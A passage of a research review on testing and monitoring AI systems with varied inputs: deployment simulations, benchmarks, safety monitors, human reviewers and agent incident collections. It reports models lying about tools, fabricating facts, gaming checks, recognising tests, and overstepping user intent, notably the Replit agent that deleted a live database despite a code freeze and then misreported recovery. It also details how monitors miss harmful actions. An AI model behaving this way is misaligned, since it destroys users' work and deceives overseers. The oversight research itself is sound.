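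Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. If a share F of queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If F is 99.9% and there are 1,000 new queries, that chance is 63%. But all the paraphrases came from the same 309 requests, so the experiment is a better test of new wordings than of new subjects. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to fairly small models.

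### Replaying real conversations

Both methods assume that the evaluator has queries like those the system will meet. A developer with an earlier model in use can get them from that model's logs. In June 2026, OpenAI published the largest test so far of how well this works. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A third model checked the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The rate of bad behaviour in the simulation served as the forecast for the new model after release.

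The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The inputs were extremely varied, although the researchers left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

The simulation predicted the direction of changes between models more often than OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the existing test seven (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, for which it gave every model a perfect score and so predicted no change. When smaller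 changes are included, the gap is narrower, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

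For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses before they looked at the outcomes. The first was that the simulation would forecast better than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. This failed. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few of the forecasts show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

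| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate couldn't have shown. It was badly wrong about fabricated facts, which are claims the model presented as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. Because the scoring rule gives common behaviours more influence, this one error reversed the overall result. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight cases.

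The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did. It did so for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the older test's forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as confirmation. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more often than about three times in 100,000 replies. Their audit found none, though this conclusion depends on the audit being able to detect any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

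The first hypothesis failed, which counts against the idea that broad deployments are unpredictable. ChatGPT is about as broad as a deployment can be, yet for nine of the 20 behaviours the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between models. Like those of the tax office's help line, its inputs seem to be varied but to come in a fairly stable mix. However, for the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during those weeks, so users may not have caused the weekly variation.

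These forecasts are also averages over all conversations, which a sample can measure even when the conversations vary widely. They don't show whether GPT-5.4 handled some unusual kind of request very badly. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

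Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual, an advantage that has little to do with coverage. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional evaluation. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled.

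### Where the largest errors came from

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. The researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this before the model's release, although nobody had been looking for it. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from only one fairly common behaviour. The simulation later predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming that the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have been closer, wrong by a factor of about three.

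An error like this may have arisen because users started asking different things, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own conversations, gathered after release. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. They then ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the two simulated results to isolate the effect of the change in conversations.

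The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. If they are right, the study's largest error was largely an engineering problem. The variety of users' requests contributed much less to the errors.

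This is evidence against input breadth being the main obstacle to evaluation, but it isn't decisive. The two sets of conversations came from the same product, only a couple of months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work if models' capabilities suddenly expanded. Tool outputs are also inputs to the model. A chatbot with a browser can open any page on the web, and pages change, so variety probably explains some of the difficulty of reproducing its environment.

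### Replaying the work of coding agents

The environment is a much bigger problem for coding agents. A single session can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and other systems, and nobody can restore all of them exactly as they were on the day of the session. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems instead would be too dangerous.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools by making up a plausible response to each command the agent issued. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with a coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to some network services.

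They then showed another model a real continuation of each session alongside a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached 4. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the next model had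 a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

This suggests that overseers of agents can reproduce even a very complicated environment well enough to fool a capable judge. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast behaviour. The ChatGPT forecasts were checked against what the new model did after release, but the published results for coding agents include no such check for GPT-5.5. The simulation also covered only sessions where OpenAI had the complete code, which may have been easier to reproduce.

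Breadth seems to matter most because it makes realistic tests harder to build. OpenAI had the original sessions, the old code and a store of past commands because its own staff had done the work on its own systems. A company that sells a coding agent to thousands of customers would need the same material from each of them, whereas a realistic test of an invoice reader needs only the invoices.

### Using public conversations instead

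Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether evaluators could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

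The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations two or three years old. In the main study, which made the same comparison for three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also predicted which of two models would misbehave more, with about 64% accuracy.

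The average error hides a big difference between kinds of behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories that seemed most connected with agents, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and promising to carry on in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with an overall error of about three, because six such categories out of 19 would make a simple average far higher. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, so it is safer to conclude that the errors were much larger for these six than to rely on the number 37.

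The comparison measures how badly WildChat matches agentic use, so it doesn't prove that agents are harder to test because they are more varied. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting. Few would give a model any reason to use tools or do a long piece of work. WildChat would be an equally poor guide to a very narrow agent that only renamed files, because it contains hardly any conversations of that sort either. A collection of agent sessions might predict agents' behaviour well, however varied the sessions were.

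The "real" rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in a dedicated coding tool, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone can forecast a coding agent's behaviour. The mismatch wasn't total, since GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, one of the six behaviours, occurred in WildChat at a rate similar to the real one.

### What benchmarks leave out

Most people who choose an AI system have neither private logs nor the means to replay them, so they depend on published benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the work people do in the United States. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to a government classification of jobs and skills, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches.

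The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields accounted for 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. The number of tasks in a benchmark was a poor guide to its coverage. WebShop, which simulates online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the fields of work in the classification, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

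Employment is an imperfect comparison for the hypothesis because programmers probably use agents far more than managers do, so the benchmarks may represent the current use of agents better than they represent the labour market. The imbalance probably arises because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, developers favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. If they are right, checkability partly determines which situations get tested. A study that compared well-tested and poorly tested deployments could then mistake the effect of checkability for an effect of breadth.

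Even a task from the right field can be easier in a benchmark than at work, because whoever writes it usually supplies the documents it needs. Hua and Lian (2026) measured this effect in *WorkWorlds*. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, including which files each employee could open. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned real events at the company into eight tasks and chose the files an agent would need for each. Three agents then did every task both with the experts' selection and with everything the employee could see.

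The experts chose a median of nine files, while in half of the tasks the employee could see 775. The agents met 76.7% of the criteria for good work with the experts' files and 68.0% with all the files. The 8.7-percentage-point difference has a wide margin of error (1.0 to 15.6) because there were only eight tasks, all from one company.

The agents did worse with the full set of files mainly because they didn't find what they needed. They read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the small selection and 72.8% with the full set. When they found it, they did about equally well, with pass rates of 82.7% and 84.2%. With the full set, the agents had to do the searching that the experts had already done for the small selection, but the extra files didn't seem to confuse them.

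This is one of the few experiments that vary the breadth of an agent's inputs while keeping the task fixed, though it varies the amount of surrounding material and not the number of kinds of request. It also reveals an error that a bigger sample wouldn't reduce, because even three thousand tests with hand-picked files would only measure how well agents work with hand-picked files.

The size of the error depends on who selects the files and which agent takes the test. Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average. Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points from the experts' selections and Claude Opus 5 gained 6.2, so a company that relied on the test with those files would have underestimated the difference between the two agents. In one task the agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files, possibly because the experts had left out records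 that helped explain the evidence.

An evaluator can largely avoid this problem when testing an invoice reader, because the test can give the system exactly what it will receive in use, a single invoice. When the system is an agent with free access to a company's files, someone has to decide how much of the company to include in the test.

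## Watching a system while it runs

No test covers everything a system will encounter, so overseers also have to monitor it in use. They record what it does, define normal behaviour, set a rule for raising alarms, have a person or a program judge each alarm, and act on the real ones. Variability can interfere with every step. Broad inputs make normal behaviour harder to define, broad outputs allow more kinds of harm, and long runs spread the evidence across many actions.

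### Keeping a record and defining normal

The invoice reader's record is a scanned page and a number, but an agent's record is far longer, even for a simple job. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. An auditor looking for one wrong assumption would have to read all of it. The evidence of a problem can also be spread across several parts of the log. If an agent copies a customer list into a folder early in a session and publishes the folder hours later, neither step looks wrong until somebody connects them.

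A fuller record can make a monitor worse. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Anthropic's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the engineers added the agent's own explanations and the results its tools returned, the monitor got worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted. They suspect that a shorter record is easier to read.

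Even with a good record, overseers have to decide what counts as unusual. Rao and colleagues collected the difficulties practitioners face from three workshops in 2025 and from 87 papers. Participants didn't know how to set a baseline, how far a system could depart from it before someone should act, or what to do about an anomaly. Correct answers for live inputs often arrive late, cost too much to obtain or never arrive, so a fall in accuracy can be hard to see. Logs are often split across parts of the infrastructure, and long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor.

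Broad inputs make the baseline problem worse. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a request is of a kind not in the log. In the earlier Good-Turing example, it would raise about 12 alarms per 10,000 requests for the first deployment and about 1,800 for the second. The second deployment's overseers would have to drop the rule or define the kinds more broadly, and broader definitions let more harmful requests pass as normal.

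Some of the variety that practitioners complain about, though, comes from differences between deployments. One participant told Rao and colleagues that every use case calculates its metrics differently, which prevents the organisation from building shared monitoring tools. A company with a hundred narrow products could have that problem too. The NIST report also doesn't compare failure rates in narrow and broad deployments, so it describes what practitioners find hard but doesn't test whether breadth is the cause.

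### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Suppose a coding agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten. If the monitor also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. At 1%, it raises about 10,000.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
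| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | under 2 hours |

In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one here, so the reviewers' workload depends far more on f than on s. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add a thousand alarms, while catching the tenth harmful action would add only one.

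Overseers can reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic's monitor has two stages. The first, a fast filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real commands from the company's own staff. The second, a slower check of what the filter flagged, reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

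A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 false alarms per million harmless commands. People have to review few of them, because the monitor blocks the command and prompts the agent to find a safer way. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. This addresses the base-rate problem, but only where blocking is safe. For example, withholding a retail chatbot's reply to a customer who describes symptoms of poisoning may do more harm than sending it.

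OpenAI's experience also suggests that broad deployments don't have to produce more alerts than reviewers can handle. The company monitored tens of millions of its staff's coding-agent sessions over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest severity. That rate, at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, doesn't measure how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported separately, but employees may overlook the same things as the monitor.

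The two companies' monitors also differ in timing. Anthropic's checks a command before the agent runs it, whereas OpenAI's checked actions afterwards, though the company hoped to make it fast enough to check them beforehand. A five-minute delay is acceptable if the agent makes a faulty edit that somebody can undo, but if it emails the customer list to a stranger, the alarm comes too late to prevent the harm.

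### Why variety should raise the false-alarm rate

A system that can do more kinds of harm needs more rules to catch them, and each rule brings its own false alarms. If k rules each wrongly flag a share f of harmless actions, independently, together they flag a share 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. One rule that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless actions raises 500 false alarms in a million such actions, and twenty rules like it raise nearly 10,000, or fewer if the rules overlap. Anthropic's monitor has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions.

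Broad inputs cause a different problem, because behaviour that is suspicious in one setting is normal in another. A refund of 400 euros would be odd for a paperback but ordinary for a sofa. If a retailer sells both, a single limit will either flag ordinary sofa refunds or miss suspicious paperback refunds. Separate limits solve this if the retailer has seen enough refunds of each kind to set them.

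Both arguments assume that the overseers want to keep catching the same share of harm. They can instead keep the number of alarms constant and accept that more variety will lead to more misses, which nobody sees.

There is little evidence that variety raises false alarms in practice. No study seems to have broadened a deployment, kept its monitor fixed and counted the false alarms. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the closest study, an outside stress test of Anthropic's monitor. The test's 128 scenarios varied the risk of an action and how many objects it could affect. The monitor wrongly blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions and let through 81.0% of unacceptable ones.

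Some actions, such as edits to files within the project, never reach Anthropic's classifier, the model that judges the commands. Among the riskier actions that should reach it, the false-alarm rate was 31.9% and the miss rate was 70.3%. Both are far worse than Anthropic's figures of 0.4% and 17%, so a different trade-off between the two errors can't explain the gap. But these rates come from a stress test, which selects for difficult scenarios, and such scenarios could produce this result even if they were all similar.

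### Misbehaviour the monitor hasn't met

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on broad outputs. It tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of answers, with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer in each pair. The misbehaviour fell into three types: breaches of safety rules or permissions, sycophancy and bias (such as switching to a wrong answer because the prompt hinted at it), and specification gaming.

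Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), but the balance also depended on the type of misbehaviour. Monitors were best at catching safety breaches. Asking them to quote evidence helped them catch more, but false alarms rose sharply. They raised few false alarms about sycophancy but missed a lot of it, and asking for evidence hardly helped, possibly because there is often no single passage to quote. The same instruction may therefore not suit both types of misbehaviour.

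The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor to see whether learning to detect one type of misbehaviour would help it detect others. Training on insecure code cut the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on sycophancy, the monitor missed few cases in almost every category, but only because it flagged between 64% and 93% of acceptable answers. Even after training on the whole collection, it missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

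A slightly larger model showed the same pattern, although the strongest current models might transfer better. The trained monitor would be close to ideal for a deployment that can go wrong in only one way, but its excellent score on insecure code would create dangerous false confidence if the deployment could go wrong in many ways. Half of the benchmark's answers were bad, so the results don't show what share of alarms would be correct in ordinary use.

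### How reliably models judge long and open-ended work

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on a simpler task. Each model received an agent's work and one requirement, such as not revealing the hidden instructions, and had to decide whether the work met it. Human annotators had already determined the right answers. The score averages accuracy on the requirements that were met and accuracy on those that weren't, so guessing scores 50.

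The best model scored 94.7 on research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). On records of coding agents' work, which averaged about 49,400 tokens, the best score was 89.4. People also scored lower on the coding records, averaging 90.5 compared with 94.5 on the reports. Asking a judge to check four or five requirements at once lowered every tested model's score on the coding records, often by more than ten points. A majority vote among three to five answers from the same judge helped, but further votes added little because the remaining errors were consistent.

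A score of 89.4 may be good enough for comparing agents but is poor for monitoring. A judge that wrongly flagged 10.6% of harmless actions would raise about 106,000 false alarms in the million-action example. Using different judges together might help correct their errors, since three leading models shared only about a fifth of their errors on the coding records.

Peng and colleagues left out requirements that called for subjective judgment, so their results show the effect of long, complicated records, not of open-ended criteria. Evidence on open-ended criteria is weaker. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping, compares a model's classifications with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with people was 0.84 for sentence completions, 0.88 for a word-association task and 0.81 for long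 passages. The two people agreed with each other at 0.87, 0.90 and 0.83. Agreement was lowest for long passages, as expected, but with 50 responses per task the difference could easily be chance.

Giving the judge an answer key doesn't guarantee better agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge that had the correct answers reached a kappa of 0.81 with one human rater and 0.73 with another, on 235 responses. That judge was an older model doing a different task, so its scores are only loosely comparable with the 0.81 for long passages. The three models that judged compliance with OpenAI's specification had an overall agreement of only 0.42. How vague the standard is may therefore matter more than how open-ended the output is.

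In its review of earlier work, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that models score much as people do when the task is structured and the criteria are explicit, but that researchers have done too little testing on other kinds of tasks. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) cites JUDGE-BENCH, a 2025 benchmark on which models' agreement with people varied widely by task and by model. An overseer of a broad deployment would therefore have to validate a judge separately on each main kind of work, while the invoice reader's owners could do it once.

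### What human reviewers catch

People are often the last safeguard, and they can be a weak one. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command in one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

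Anthropic sells the monitored product. The testers may also have been less careful than a developer at work, because none of their own data was at risk. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, so they may not be much more careful than the testers.

This result partly counts against the hypothesis. The commands varied, but the reviewer's task of reading a request and pressing one of two buttons was as repetitive as any in a narrow deployment. Attention fell as requests accumulated, so repetition and the rarity of danger may have reduced it more than variety did. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan may give them more to disagree with, but they can evidently still object.

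One possible improvement is to show people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with more than 420 participants, using GPT-5-mini and questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, people alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time, just above the model's own 37.7%.

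People with assistance outscored the model by less than one question in 122. Assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. The second figure matters more for oversight, because a reviewer adds nothing by agreeing with the model when it is right.

On all 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The best way of choosing between their answers scored 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence predicted poorly which questions these were, and did no better than chance on the deception questions.

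Another form of help split each question into parts and sent people the doubtful ones. It raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents but failed on deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The participants weren't experts, and experts might correct the model more often. The results still give some support to the hypothesis, because help that works for one kind of case can be useless for another, and overseers of a narrow deployment need to find only one kind that works.

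### Fieldwork in a fly laboratory

Passi and Singh studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between steering an agent before a run, monitoring it during the run, and auditing its work afterwards.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted error and passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited the steps, and a monitor that checked only the final output would have missed it. The required output was a few numbers, about as narrow as the invoice reader's, but the agent could reach them in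 many ways.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. A glance at the plot could expose many different errors in the earlier steps. Passi and Singh recommend a few informative cues of this sort over a display of everything the agent does. However, the plot would still look plausible if every label were off by one video frame. An agent can introduce this error when it moves data between programming languages, because some count from zero and others from one.

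This cue worked because the researcher knew how flies walk and the task stayed the same long enough to make a plot worthwhile. Someone overseeing an agent whose task changes every hour would need a new cue each time, and might not know enough about the subject to choose one. Steering can reduce the need for such cues, for example by limiting which folders an agent can open or giving it a partial solution. But the user has to anticipate what might go wrong, which is also what makes writing instructions difficult.

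### A short list of forbidden outcomes

An overseer might reply that a monitor only has to recognise and block a few outcomes that must never happen, such as a deleted database or a customer list sent to a stranger. It doesn't need to understand everything a system could do.

Anthropic's results give this reply some support. Its monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside the company and 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions, although artificial cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the monitor is designed never to approve, even at the user's request, so the decision doesn't depend on what the user was trying to do.

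Most dangerous actions are acceptable in some circumstances, though. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. The list of dangerous actions was short, but users can phrase permission in many ways, so the variety of inputs still made the monitor's job harder. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

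Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one can be a serious leak. Anthropic now has the monitor check the destination before the agent uploads anything. The short list therefore works best when the action itself, or a fact the monitor can easily look up, reveals the outcome and nobody has a good reason to want that outcome.

The list doesn't help when harm has no distinctive form. The agent that used one fly to represent the rest did nothing forbidden, and a chatbot's bad advice about a cleaning product looks much like good advice. To catch either, a monitor would need the right answer, or at least a way to work it out.

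### Leaving the check to the user

Sometimes only the user knows what the right answer is. Two doctors may want summaries of the same patient's history, one to look for chronic conditions and the other to check whether a new drug is safe. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that the software should therefore help each user check the output at the time of use. They compare this to an email program that marks a message as possible spam and lets the recipient decide.

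A summary's most dangerous errors are often omissions, which are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to question. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest that the software could summarise what it left out, or group the omitted material so that the user can scan it. They recognise that a summary of the omissions could also contain confidently worded errors.

Checking at the time of use copes with broad inputs by dividing the work among the people who know each case best. But it relies on their attention, which the permission study suggests is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that people lose the skills needed for oversight as they hand over more of the work. A doctor who has read only summaries for a year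 may be slower to notice that one has left out an allergy. The clerk who checks the invoice reader could lose skill in the same way, so a narrow deployment offers little protection against this problem.

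## What the records of AI agent incidents show

Since 2025, people have published many accounts of AI agents doing real damage. These accounts show where oversight failed outside tests, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it fails.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent made by Replit, a software-development platform. According to a news account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days on the app, a front end for a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but later found that it had erased the database. According to SaaStr, the database had held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

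SaaStr reports that the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned no results. The commands destroyed live data because Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent then told him, wrongly, that nothing could be restored. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a way to roll back database changes, but the agent had no access to it. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

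Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also started work on a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

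It is unclear which of the three jobs of oversight failed. Lemkin had foreseen the danger and repeated a clear rule many times, so the instructions covered this case. But the freeze was only an instruction, and nobody had told the agent or Lemkin that the development database was also the live one. An evaluation could easily have missed the problem too, since it would normally use a copy of the database.

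The clearest failure was in monitoring, because nothing checked the commands before they took effect. Lemkin noticed the loss soon afterwards, but relied on the agent's claim about whether he could roll back the deletion. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", which may be no more reliable than its claim about the rollback.

The variety of Lemkin's requests seems to have had little to do with the incident, since he had spent nine days on one app. The danger came from one aspect of how Replit had set up its databases.

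### How failures get into the collections

Several groups have collected cases like this one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 issues (fault reports that users post on a project's public page) about 13 coding models and tools. They used a vote among three language models to narrow these to 789 relevant issues, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 221 of these failures and ran a destructive command in 134 (a failure can belong to both groups). The researchers rated 326 of the 547 (60%) as high or critical in severity.

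The incidents in a second collection are much milder. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass discarded claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, and human checkers judged that 93% of a sample were genuine. In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer or lost trust. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. However, the model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, the lowest rate for any label.

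The two results are compatible. People rarely file a fault report when an agent misreads a request and then corrects itself, whereas session logs record minor complaints along with serious ones. The apparent severity of agent failures therefore depends heavily on how the cases were collected.

The same problem can create a false pattern, such as apparently strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses from 17 kinds of source. Each record has a supporting quotation, and a second person checked them all. In 92 records nobody had attacked the system, and 87 of those involved real harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents.

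Most of the difference comes from how the events became public. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 were weaknesses that researchers had reported or demonstrated, usually before anyone was harmed, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. The remaining records describe attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures. Harm occurred in 6 of the 7 involving assistants and 30 of the 33 involving autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the pattern to autonomy, and anyone who ranked the same records by variability could easily make the same mistake.

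*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 695 incidents in two public catalogues, including the AI Incident Database, where the Replit deletion is incident 1152. It identifies 12 kinds of failure between people and agents, such as an agent acting beyond what its user thought they had delegated. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked mostly alone. Greater autonomy changed what the person could still see, stop or undo, and it harmed people who had never used the agent.

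The researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. All 23 fitted the existing 12 kinds, but if the rest of the unselected records were similar, the search missed roughly 230 incidents.

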